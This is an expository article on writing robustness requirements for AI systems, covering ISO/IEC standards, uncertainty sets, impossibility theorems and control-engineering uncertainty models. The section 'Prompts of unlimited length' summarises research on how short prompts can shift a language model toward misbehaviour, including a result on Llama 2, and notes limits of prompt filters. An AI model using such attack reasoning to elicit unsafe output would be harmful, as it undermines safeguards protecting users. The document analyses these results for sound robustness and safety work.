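# Bounded uncertainty sets in robustness requirements for AI systems

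## What a robustness requirement has to say

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. A bridge has to withstand more wind than on an average day, and a speech recogniser has to cope with a cheap microphone. A robustness requirement makes that ability an obligation that a buyer, a regulator or a colleague can check. It can take two forms. The first is a universal guarantee, which promises performance under all conditions, with no stated limit. The second comes from engineers who design feedback controllers for aircraft and machinery. They specify a bounded set of ways reality may differ from their model, called an uncertainty set, and require a stated level of performance over that set.

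The international standards for artificial intelligence (AI), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define robustness in the first way. Their 2021 technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, defines it as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the wording is broad so that it doesn't exclude problems such as hardware failure. The phrase also appears in ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems. The software-architecture project arc42 quotes it from that standard beside a 2012 definition, in which a robust product continues to function under "abnormal" circumstances. "Abnormal" covers fewer circumstances than "any",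 but its limits are hardly clearer.

The same glossary defines a requirement as a statement of a need together with "its associated constraints and conditions". The definition of robustness has no conditions, so nobody can use it as a requirement without adding some. No system could meet the definition literally, since an image classifier, for example, can't identify objects when the camera's lens cap is on. ISO/IEC probably didn't mean it literally. The report's workflow for assessing a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour by adjusting many weighted connections) begins with a statement of robustness goals, and one question at that step is how robust the system has to be.

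ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a later part of the series in a draft dated 8 December 2025, repeats the definition word for word, but its practical instructions differ in kind from that definition. Before design begins, developers are to specify the perturbations (particular deviations from normal conditions) that the system should withstand. They should describe the type, variability and intensity of each perturbation and justify the choice, and they must set thresholds for acceptable performance.

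In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The draft uses "shall" for setting thresholds and for describing the intended domain and the atypical circumstances under study, but "should" for formally describing intensity. A developer could therefore meet every obligation without stating precisely how much noise or fog the threshold applies to. A developer who sets no threshold at the start may also set one after measuring a baseline, and could then choose a number the system already reaches.

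The draft has not become a standard. Voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record of the project, but ISO/IEC's catalogue still lists it as under development.

### Domains and bounded attributes

Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), already has much of the vocabulary for the missing conditions. It is a full standard on proving properties of networks mathematically, and it calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates. A domain is the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that a person or a machine can distinguish by quantity or quality. One example is a face-capture system, whose domain can be tested because each attribute has a number. Faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, detection typically needs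 more than 70% of the face in view, and performance degrades once the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on.

ISO/IEC calls a domain "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects. Its example is the set of colour images of *n* pixels: with 256 levels for each of three colours, there are at most 256³ⁿ of them. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, that number has more than 362,000 digits. The set is finite, but it contains every possible picture of that size, including television static, so a guarantee covering all of it would again be universal. A requirement needs to limit the attributes instead, for example to a stated number of degrees of tilt or decibels of noise. The standard again makes this a recommendation, with the wording that attributes "should be bounded in the robustness specification".

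Two further distinctions in the standard apply to any requirement. The first is between local and global properties. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one sample. For example, if the network correctly labels a photograph as a car, it must also label every rotation of that photograph within 5 degrees as a car. A proof for one photograph does not cover any other. A global property holds over all possible inputs, and it makes sense to write one only where the inputs have a meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft. The second distinction is between yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the variation under this threshold?", and questions whose answer is a size, such as "What is the largest stable domain?" That size is close to what control engineers call a robustness margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the system violate its requirement.

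### The requirement as a formula

Let *e* stand for one condition the system may meet, *E* for the uncertainty set, *P*(*e*) for the system's performance under condition *e*, and *t* for the lowest acceptable performance. The requirement is then

*P*(*e*) ≥ *t* for every *e* in *E*.

This amounts to requiring that *P* reach *t* for the worst member of *E*, since *P* is at least as high for every other member. The formula describes an ordinary acceptance test if *E* contains only the normal condition, and the universal guarantee if *E* contains every condition.

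The choice of *E* can decide whether a system passes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a road-sign classifier is right 96% of the time on upright signs and loses half a percentage point for every degree of tilt, and the threshold is 90%. If *E* covers tilts of up to 5 degrees either way, the worst accuracy is 93.5% and the classifier passes. If *E* covers tilts of up to 20 degrees, the worst accuracy is 86% and it fails. The classifier's margin is 12 degrees, the tilt at which its accuracy falls to the threshold (96 − 0.5 × 12 = 90), which is 7 degrees more than the smaller set requires.

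The shape of *E* matters as much as its size. Suppose dim light lowers the same classifier's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Accuracy is then 91% with a 10-degree tilt alone and 92% with dim light alone, both acceptable. With a tilted sign in dim light, it falls to 87% if the losses simply add up, and the combined loss may be larger than that. Whether the classifier meets its requirement therefore depends on whether *E* includes tilt and dim light together or only separately. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft requires developers to test perturbations separately where possible, and also in "meaningful combinations", but gives no rule for which combinations are meaningful.

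Enlarging *E* can lower the worst-case performance but never raise it. A supplier can therefore make almost any threshold easy to meet by shrinking *E*, and a regulator can make almost any threshold unreachable by enlarging it. A claim such as "90% accuracy, robust" conveys very little unless *E* is stated with it.

### The parts of a complete requirement

The formula covers performance, the uncertainty set and the threshold. Someone who has to build to a requirement or sign it off needs more than these. The table lists seven parts of a requirement, with an invented example for a system that recognises German speech.

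| Part | What the author has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | The measure of performance | Share of words the system gets right |
| Nominal condition | The reference point for measuring deviations | Adult speaker, quiet room, headset microphone |
| Uncertainty set | The deviations the requirement covers, with limits | Background speech at least 15 decibels quieter than the speaker |
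| Tolerated loss | How far performance may fall | At most 4 points below nominal, and never under 90% |
| Margin | How far beyond the set the first failure must lie | No failure until background speech comes within 12 decibels |
| Evidence | What counts as showing all this | 3,000 recordings sampled from across the set |
| Behaviour outside the set | What happens when the limits no longer hold | The system flags the recording for a human typist |

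The example of tolerated loss has two numbers because neither is enough alone. One method in the ISO/IEC draft counts a system as robust if its drop in performance stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 3 points, a system that falls from 60% to 58% passes and one that falls from 96% to 92% fails, although the second performs far better in both conditions. A limit on the drop measures how steady performance is, but users mostly care about its level, so the requirement also needs a floor.

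The 2021 ISO/IEC report distinguishes three kinds of method for producing evidence of robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on data and give a degree of confidence, formal methods prove a property over a whole domain, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. These methods differ in how well they can show that a requirement holds "for every *e*". If 3,000 random tests produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% under the sampling that produced the tests. This does not rule out a failing condition inside *E*, whereas a single failure refutes the requirement. A successful proof does rule out failing conditions, but ISO/IEC acknowledges that proofs usually need approximations to cope with the number of inputs and parameters in a network.

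The last row is the easiest to forget because, by definition, the performance threshold does not apply there. Under the ISO/IEC draft, robustness may come from an organisational measure, such as handing control to a human operator, in which case the test is whether the system detects that it has left its domain. The draft also allows testing beyond the domain purely to inform users. For example, a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany may be tested on recordings of Austrian German so that buyers know what to expect.

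Philosophers and policy researchers have reached a similar list from a different starting point. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote in which robustness is a relation between four things: a target that has to stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. On this view, "the system is robust" is incomplete unless all four are specified. They match the formula closely. The target is *P*, the modifier is whatever varies from one *e* to the next, the domain is *E*, and the tolerance fixes *t*. "Domain" here means a set of changes, whereas in the ISO/IEC series it means a set of inputs. The relation does not include margin, evidence or behaviour outside the set, which is reasonable because the account concerns what robustness is and leaves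 open how a supplier would demonstrate it.

Tamponi and colleagues ask two questions about robustness, "of what" and "to what", and add that the answers depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. They list the ISO/IEC definition beside several from the research literature and summarize the idea common to all of them as "small changes in input cause small changes in output". They find this summary too abstract to work with, because someone still has to specify which changes, how small, and in which output. At the time, the 2021 report was the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted, and they doubted that the planned Part 3 could supply enough detail for every context. The December draft, which appeared a few weeks after their paper, partly supports that doubt, because it contains procedures for setting thresholds but no values for them. A standard for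 every neural network could hardly specify those values, but without them each developer has to decide the substance of the requirement. Tamponi and colleagues propose that separate standards for each field list the relevant perturbations.

### Adversarial examples, distribution shift and the worst case

Most research on robustness in machine learning concerns two kinds of deviation, adversarial examples and distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The alteration is often slight, such as a faint pattern over the pixels of an image. For language models that answer medical questions, Tamponi and colleagues mention attacks that add misleading details about the patient. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. It can happen without an attacker,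 for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a product built in one country goes on sale in another.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical systems that show how different the resulting tests can be. Both use the same broad family of neural network to detect disease in images. Researchers tested the first, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six methods of attack at three strengths each. Other researchers trained the second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images, without any attack. Both groups used the same statistic, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. So *P* was the same in the two studies but *E* did not overlap, and a good result in one would be no evidence about the other.

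The two kinds of deviation also tend to call for different readings of "performance over *E*". A worst-case requirement, like the formula above, must hold for every member of the set, while an average-case requirement weights each member by how often it occurs. For example, a detector might be right 96% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, in a place with fog on one day in twenty. Its average is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 60 = 94.2%, which is above a threshold of 90%, but its worst case is 60%. An average-case requirement may be appropriate if the errors do little harm and are spread out. It is a poor guide against an attacker, who will choose fog every time, however rare it is.

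Distribution shift does not fit neatly into either of the two, because an average depends on how often each kind of input occurs, and a shift changes those frequencies. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser assessed on equal numbers of men and women and then used where 80% of the speakers are men. No single recording is unusual, but the measured performance changes. If the recogniser gets 95% of words right for men and 85% for women, it scores 90% on an even mixture, 93% when 80% of the speakers are men, and 87% when 80% are women. To protect against this, the author of a requirement can let each *e* be a mixture of speakers, say every mixture with between 20% and 80% women, and require the recogniser to meet the threshold on all of them. Performance is then an average over speakers and a worst case over mixtures. With a threshold of 88%, this recogniser passes on the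 even mixture its developers tested but fails the requirement, because it scores only 87% when 80% of the speakers are women.

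## Why performance under all conditions cannot be guaranteed

Suppose a program reads dates from scanned forms, and one form has the date 03/04/2026. The right answer is 4 March if the form is American and 3 April if it is British. A program that receives only the digits has to treat both forms alike. Guessing at random does not solve this problem. If the program answers "March" with probability *q* and "April" otherwise, its error rate on this input is *q* in Britain and 1 − *q* in the United States. These rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

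This two-world proof needs no assumption about how the program works or how much data it has learned from. It also extends from one input to all of them. For any environment with yes-or-no answers, there is a second one with the same inputs and every correct answer reversed. A predictor that is right 97% of the time in the first is right 3% of the time in the second. An uncertainty set *E* without limits contains both, so no predictor can be guaranteed more than 50% accuracy across all of *E*. Printing the country on the form helps only if *E* excludes forms with the wrong country on them, which is itself a limit on *E*.

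### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a similar result about averages, in what he called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. That is 12 mistakes in 24 guesses, so every rule is right 50% of the time, averaged over the eight histories.

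The general theorem is that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training data if every possible assignment of labels is equally likely and all errors count the same. Cross-validation chooses among several methods by testing each on data it did not train on and keeping the best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst, yet Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, over all possible problems, it beats cross-validation as often as it loses.

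Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. They argue that if all histories are equally likely, then even after a thousand tasty breakfasts the next is as likely to be bad as good, so the theorem assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything. Wolpert answers that he never advocated equal weights and uses them only as a tool. He concludes from the theorem that an algorithm's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. Knowing only that real problems are not equally likely is not enough to choose an algorithm.

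This dispute hardly matters for a robustness requirement, which must hold for every member of *E* and so depends on the worst case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well, so algorithms do not fail only on impossible tasks.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) argues that ordinary assumptions about real problems, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar answers, resolve the no-free-lunch problem for inputs that resemble the training data. These assumptions help much less with inputs that don't, because two processes can both be smooth and simple, look alike throughout the training range, and still diverge outside it.

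### Learning in one place and working in another

How much does one have to assume before a system trained in one place will work in another? Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner that has labelled examples from a source, such as some people's email marked as spam or not, and unlabelled examples from a target, such as a new user's inbox. They consider three assumptions:

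- **Covariate shift:** any given input has the same correct label in both places.
- **Similar inputs:** the two collections of inputs look alike to the kind of classifier in use.
- **A shared classifier:** some single classifier of that kind has a low error in both places.

The covariate shift assumption rules out the problem with the dates, and much of the research on adaptation relies on it. Ben-David and colleagues prove that it is not enough, even combined with either of the other assumptions. In one of their examples, evenly spaced points lie along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. When the points are close together, no rule that splits the line at a cut-off can separate the two sets well. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both. But the even-numbered points could all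 be 0 or all be 1, and the learner's data would be the same either way. For any learner, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

Re-weighting, a common remedy, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using the training data. Re-weighting cuts the error from about 100% to almost nothing in one task, but raises it from almost nothing to about 100% in the other.

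A learner can succeed on the target when its inputs are similar to the source's and a single classifier works well on both. The target error is then at most the sum of the source error, a measure of the distance between the two sets of inputs, and the shared classifier's total error on source and target. With invented values of 3%, 4 points and 2 points, the target error is at most 9%. The learner can estimate the distance from unlabelled data, but measuring the shared classifier's error takes target labels, which the learner lacks. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether that error is small.

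Another approach is to assume that every kind of target input also appears reasonably often in the source. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that adaptation should then be achievable under covariate shift. It may still require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

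Having the system detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a person can't work under all conditions either. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a no-free-lunch theorem for this kind of detection: if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may fall almost anywhere, no detector can learn to separate them reliably in every case.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

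The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Deliberate attacks are easier in spaces with many dimensions, and an image with *n* pixel values is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with the simpler case of points on a sphere of radius 1. On an ordinary globe, the band within 0.1 of the equator covers about 10% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the same band covers more than 99%. Almost every point in either half is therefore close to the other half, and no other boundary that divides the sphere equally leaves fewer points this close.

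Their theorem turns this into a bound for any classifier. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, and let *V* be the class's highest density relative to an even spread. A random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

1 − *V* × √(π/8) × exp(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2).

The formula gives about 99% for *n* = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a class spread evenly over half the sphere (*V* = 2). For a class packed into a thousandth of the sphere (*V* = 1,000), it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

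Real images are much more like the packed class, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues also show that the number of dimensions does not by itself make images easy to attack. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, and proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image. Photographs with about as many pixel values as one set of enlarged digits were far easier to attack, apparently because they vary in more complicated ways. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed" because, although every problem has some limit on robustness, that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured. A requirement for "any circumstances" does not specify the attacker's strength or the measure of perturbation.

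*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses similar geometry to connect adversarial examples to the error rate in random noise, which a tester can measure. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of a mistake. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise typically moves a copy by about 388 standard deviations, so the further change an attacker needs is tiny by comparison. For most copies to be at least ten standard deviations from any mistake, the error rate in noise would have to be below roughly 1 in 10²³.

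### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to small changes. Each example has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that each lean very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each leaning by 0.03 with random variation of size 1, their average identifies the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can make all the weak ones lean the other way.

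An attacked example whose strong feature is correct then looks exactly like an ordinary example of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier can't get both right. Such ordinary examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95% of cases whose strong feature is correct, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy on ordinary examples, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

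More data would not help here, because the conflict lies in the problem itself. Real problems may not have this conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while experiments typically use perturbations of 0.031. In a collection of house numbers, where the typical perturbation is also 0.031, the closest pair was 0.094 apart after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

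If all classes lie at least 2*r* apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands every perturbation up to *r* exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An input moved by less than *r* is still closer to its own class than to any other.

That seems to answer the objection for these collections, but Yang and colleagues raise two reservations. First, they measured samples, and other images from the same source might lie closer together. Second, a proof that a classifier exists does not show how to train one, and the robust training methods they tried did much better on training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. The trade-off is therefore proven for problems whose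 classes overlap, but on standard image sets it more likely results from current training methods.

### When the right answer changes

The same measurements show that a robustness requirement can contradict itself if it covers changes that are too large. In CIFAR-10, the image halfway between the closest pair with different labels differs from each by 0.106. A requirement that labels stay constant under any change of up to 0.11 would therefore require this image to have both labels.

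Requiring a constant output can cause errors even over a small range of inputs. For example, two short strokes can turn the 3 on a speed-limit sign for 30 into an 8. A classifier that still reads 30 meets the requirement but reports the wrong speed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated this fault, called excessive invariance, in leading robust models. They made small changes to images, within the range over which the models were provably robust, and human labellers judged that the changed images belonged to a different class. The models kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Training against ordinary adversarial examples made this problem worse.

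The inevitability theorems have a similar weakness. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, even if its true class is also different. A perfect classifier of two half-spheres would be vulnerable almost everywhere by this definition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes their results from others that count only real mistakes. These other results are also pessimistic for spread-out data, but only for classifiers that already make some mistakes.

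Requirements should therefore either specify correct outputs over *E* or keep *E* small enough that the correct output cannot change within it.

### Prompts of unlimited length

For a language model, a guarantee under all conditions would naturally have to cover prompts of any length. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such a guarantee is impossible under certain assumptions. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and an ill-behaved one with a small weight α. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved source raises that source's weight, much as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by about *e*^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart.

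Suppose α is 1 in 66 million and β is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148, and after four sentences they are roughly 7 to 1 in favour of bad behaviour. In general, there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved source's, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Wolf and colleagues estimated the parameters on Meta's LLaMA models. With ε at 0.1, their ranges give prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences. They could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. Prompts built this way made Llama 2 13B chat, a model trained to behave well, behave badly after about three sentences.

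The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the other source however long the text gets. The popular summary, that some prompt can elicit any behaviour with a probability above zero, leaves out these assumptions. The theorem covers only the model, not a separate filter that blocks its output.

A limit on prompt length removes the guarantee of failure if the limit is shorter than the formula's value, so Wolf and colleagues suggest that such limits could protect a model "in theory". This protection is weak because the formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and shorter attacks may exist. The required α also shrinks very quickly as the limit grows. With β at 5, keeping the formula's value above 1,000 sentences takes an α below about 10⁻²¹⁶⁹. Choosing the best of several answers helps little, since picking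 from 100 adds less than one sentence to the attack. Limiting what an attacker can spend is more promising than limiting length alone.

Later work has extended the negative results to defences around the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Under its assumptions, such a filter can do any two of the following, but not all three: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe.

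*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) finds that a language model must make false statements on some inputs, but that the chance of encountering those inputs can be made very small. This is reassuring about ordinary users, whose questions follow some distribution, but not about attackers.

### Contradictory, vacuous or impossible to check

A universal requirement can have three different faults, which need different repairs. One is that it is contradictory, meaning no possible system could meet it, as with the dates and the speed-limit sign. Better engineering cannot fix this, so the author has to make *E* smaller, supply the missing information, or change what has to stay stable.

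A robustness requirement is vacuous if meeting it is no evidence that a system is good. Over an unlimited *E*, a trained classifier that is right 97% of the time has a worst-case accuracy of 3% or less, because *E* includes the mirror-image environment, where the correct labels are reversed. A coin toss is right half the time in every environment, so it ranks above the classifier on worst-case accuracy. Similarly, a prompt filter that replaces every prompt with the same harmless one makes all outputs safe but the model useless. To fix a vacuous requirement, it is necessary to add a minimum level of useful performance, over a set of conditions where some systems can reach that level and others can't.

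The remaining fault is that nobody can find out whether the requirement is met. As with any large *E*, passing tests can't show that it is, and proof has limits too. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) works out what this implies for filters on language models' outputs. For a single neural network of fixed size, the obstacle is usually computing time. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that computing a network's exact accuracy under attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

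For language models, it is often unclear what one would need to prove. *BarrierSteer* (2026) adapts a control-engineering method for keeping a machine within a safe set of states, but explicitly states that it offers no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a perfect classifier of safe text for all possible prompts and answers, but the safety data are finite.

### Properties that do hold for every input

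Engineers do rely on some guarantees that hold for all inputs. In a type-safe programming language, a program that passes the compiler's checks will never multiply a number by a customer's name, whatever the customer types. A steering controller can end with a line of code that limits every command to between −10 and 10 degrees, so the final command stays in that range for every camera image, including adversarial and completely black ones.

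The two-world proof doesn't apply to these properties because they don't depend on which world the system is in. The country determines whether "4 March" is correct, but it has no effect on whether a number lies between −10 and 10. These properties are also easy to check because a simple mechanism enforces them. The proof for the steering limit covers one line of code, and it would be the same if a random number generator replaced the neural network before it. A learned network can have such properties too. Some researchers build networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. The design guarantees this for every input, though it doesn't make any particular answer correct.

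Rice's theorem still allows a proof about a single program, because it only rules out a procedure that correctly classifies all programs by their behavior. Compilers also avoid this limit by being stricter than necessary and rejecting some harmless programs, such as one with a faulty line that would never run. Programmers accept this conservatism because they can usually rewrite the line.

Even these guarantees have conditions. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four for any proof that a program is safe: the proof checker must work correctly, the theory it relies on must be sound, the mathematical definition must capture what people mean by "safe", and the model in the proof must match the system in use. The steering limit holds for all inputs, but it can fail if a faulty chip skips the line of code that enforces it or the motor turns the wheels further than commanded.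 The proof also shows only that the command stays within 10 degrees, and 10 degrees may be far too much on a motorway.

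## How control engineers describe uncertainty

A feedback system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct it. For example, a motor might move a television camera along a rail. A sensor reads the camera's position, and a computer compares it with the position the director wants and sets the motor's speed. Engineers call what they want to control, here the motor and camera, the plant, and they call the computer's rule the controller. A simple rule sets the speed to the remaining distance multiplied by a constant, called the gain. With a gain of 5 per second, a camera 10 centimetres from its target moves at 50 centimetres per second and slows down as it gets closer. A higher gain brings the camera to its target sooner.

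To choose the gain, an engineer needs a description of the plant. The simplest is that the camera always moves at exactly the speed the computer commands. This nominal model is slightly wrong, because the motor takes time to respond and each measurement is already old when the computer uses it. At a low gain the error hardly matters, because feedback keeps correcting for it. At a high gain the camera can overshoot its target before the computer reacts, then overshoot again on the way back. If each swing is larger than the last, the loop is unstable, so a small error in the model can lead to failure.

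Control engineers deal with this by designing for a set of models instead of one. *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems* (Schuster, 2020), a lecture on systems with a single input and a single output, divides the work into two steps. The engineer first determines the uncertainty set ("clarify what we know about what we don't know"), then checks that the control loop stays stable for every model in the set. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) notes that engineers can also attach probabilities to the models. The methods below don't use probabilities, so they give worst-case guarantees.

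### Parameter intervals

The most direct way to describe an uncertainty set is to keep the model's equations and let their parameters vary. The University of Stuttgart's *Theory of Robust Control* gives an example with two masses joined by a spring, in which the controller pushes one mass to position the other. The masses and the spring's stiffness each have a nominal value of 1 and can be up to 20% higher or lower. Each combination of these values is a different system in the set. The controller stabilises the nominal system, but random samples from the set show that it fails to stabilise some of the others.

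Engineers write each uncertain number as its nominal value plus a scaled deviation. A mass between 0.8 and 1.2 kg becomes 1 + 0.2δ kg, with δ between −1 and 1. This scaling makes deviations in kilograms comparable with deviations in newtons per metre, so one number can describe the size of both.

Intervals account for errors in a model's parameter values, but not for physical effects the model omits. If the real spring has a vibration of its own that the equations leave out, no choice of masses and stiffness will reproduce it.

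### Errors that grow with frequency

When a model leaves out some of the physics, engineers need an uncertainty set that doesn't depend on particular equations. A steady sine wave fed into a stable linear plant comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and usually delayed. For each frequency, engineers record both changes as an arrow (a complex number) whose length is the amplification and whose angle is the lag. The arrows for all frequencies together describe the plant completely.

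Let *G* be the nominal model's arrow at some frequency. The multiplicative uncertainty set contains every plant whose arrow has the form

*G* × (1 + *W*Δ).

The weight *W* is the largest relative error the engineer allows for at each frequency. Δ is any stable linear system that never amplifies a wave, so its size is at most 1 at every frequency. If *W* is 0.1, the tip of the real arrow lies in a disc around the tip of *G*, with a radius of 10% of *G*'s length. The engineer doesn't need to know the missing equations, but does need to know how large an error the missing physics can cause, which usually takes measurements. *W* usually rises with frequency because models tend to be least accurate for fast changes.

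The camera's delay is an example of how to calculate *W*. Suppose the nominal model has no delay, while the real delay is unknown but at most 0.1 seconds. A delay of τ seconds doesn't change a wave's size but turns its arrow through an angle of ωτ, where ω is the frequency in radians per second (rad/s; one cycle per second is about 6.28 rad/s). The tips of two arrows of length 1 with this angle between them are 2 sin(ωτ/2) apart, and that distance is the relative error.

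| Frequency | Duration of one cycle | Part of a cycle lost to a 0.1 s delay | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 6.3 s | 1/63 | 10% |
| 5 rad/s | 1.3 s | 1/13 | 49% |
| 10.5 rad/s | 0.6 s | 1/6 | 100% |
| 31.4 rad/s | 0.2 s | 1/2 | 200% |

The error passes 100% near 10.5 rad/s. There the disc becomes large enough to contain zero, so the set includes a plant that doesn't respond at all. At higher frequencies, the set also includes plants that move left when the controller pushes right. Above about this frequency, the model is no longer reliable, so the loop must respond more and more weakly as changes get faster.

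A delay only turns the arrow, but the disc also includes arrows that are longer or shorter than the nominal one. Engineers accept this larger set because it is much easier to analyse. This makes the analysis conservative, because a controller that fails somewhere in the disc might still work with every delay that can occur.

### Pulling out the uncertain parts

Before testing a loop, engineers separate what they know about it from what they don't, which they call "pulling out" the uncertainty. Newton's second law with an uncertain mass is a small example. The acceleration is *a* = *F*/*m*, with *m* = 1 + 0.2δ. Multiplying both sides by the mass and rearranging gives *a* = *F* − 0.2δ*a*. Engineers then define a signal that enters the uncertain part, *z* = 0.2*a*, and a signal that leaves it, *w* = δ*z*. The law becomes *a* = *F* − *w*, which contains no uncertain numbers, and the uncertainty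 is all in a separate box that turns *z* into *w*.

The same method works for a whole machine, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. The engineer gives every uncertain part its own pair of signals, *w* and *z*, and removes the part from the loop. The engineer then calculates how everything that remains, including the controller, turns each *w* into each *z*. The result is a known system, *M*. The removed parts form a second system, Δ, which is a matrix with one block per uncertain part along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, points out that engineers can rearrange any linear system this way, however its parts are connected. *M* absorbs all the weights, so the limit on the size of Δ is always 1.

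Setting an entry of Δ to zero assumes that the error in one part of the machine does not depend on the signals in another. An engineer who can't justify the zeros has to let every entry of Δ vary, which makes the uncertainty unstructured.

Even the grouping of errors into blocks affects which cases the set contains. In one University of Stuttgart example, two errors can both be 0.9 if each has its own block, but not if they share one, because the squares of errors in a shared block must sum to less than 1.

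### The small-gain theorem and robust stability

The small-gain theorem gives a simple condition under which no Δ in the set can make the loop of *M* and Δ unstable. If *M* is stable and amplifies waves by a factor of less than 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for every stable Δ of size at most 1. A wave going round the loop passes through *M* and Δ in turn. If *M* shrinks it to 80% and Δ cannot enlarge it, at most 80% is left after one trip and 64% after two, and the wave dies out. By contrast, a public-address system howls when the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker and each trip round the loop makes the sound louder.

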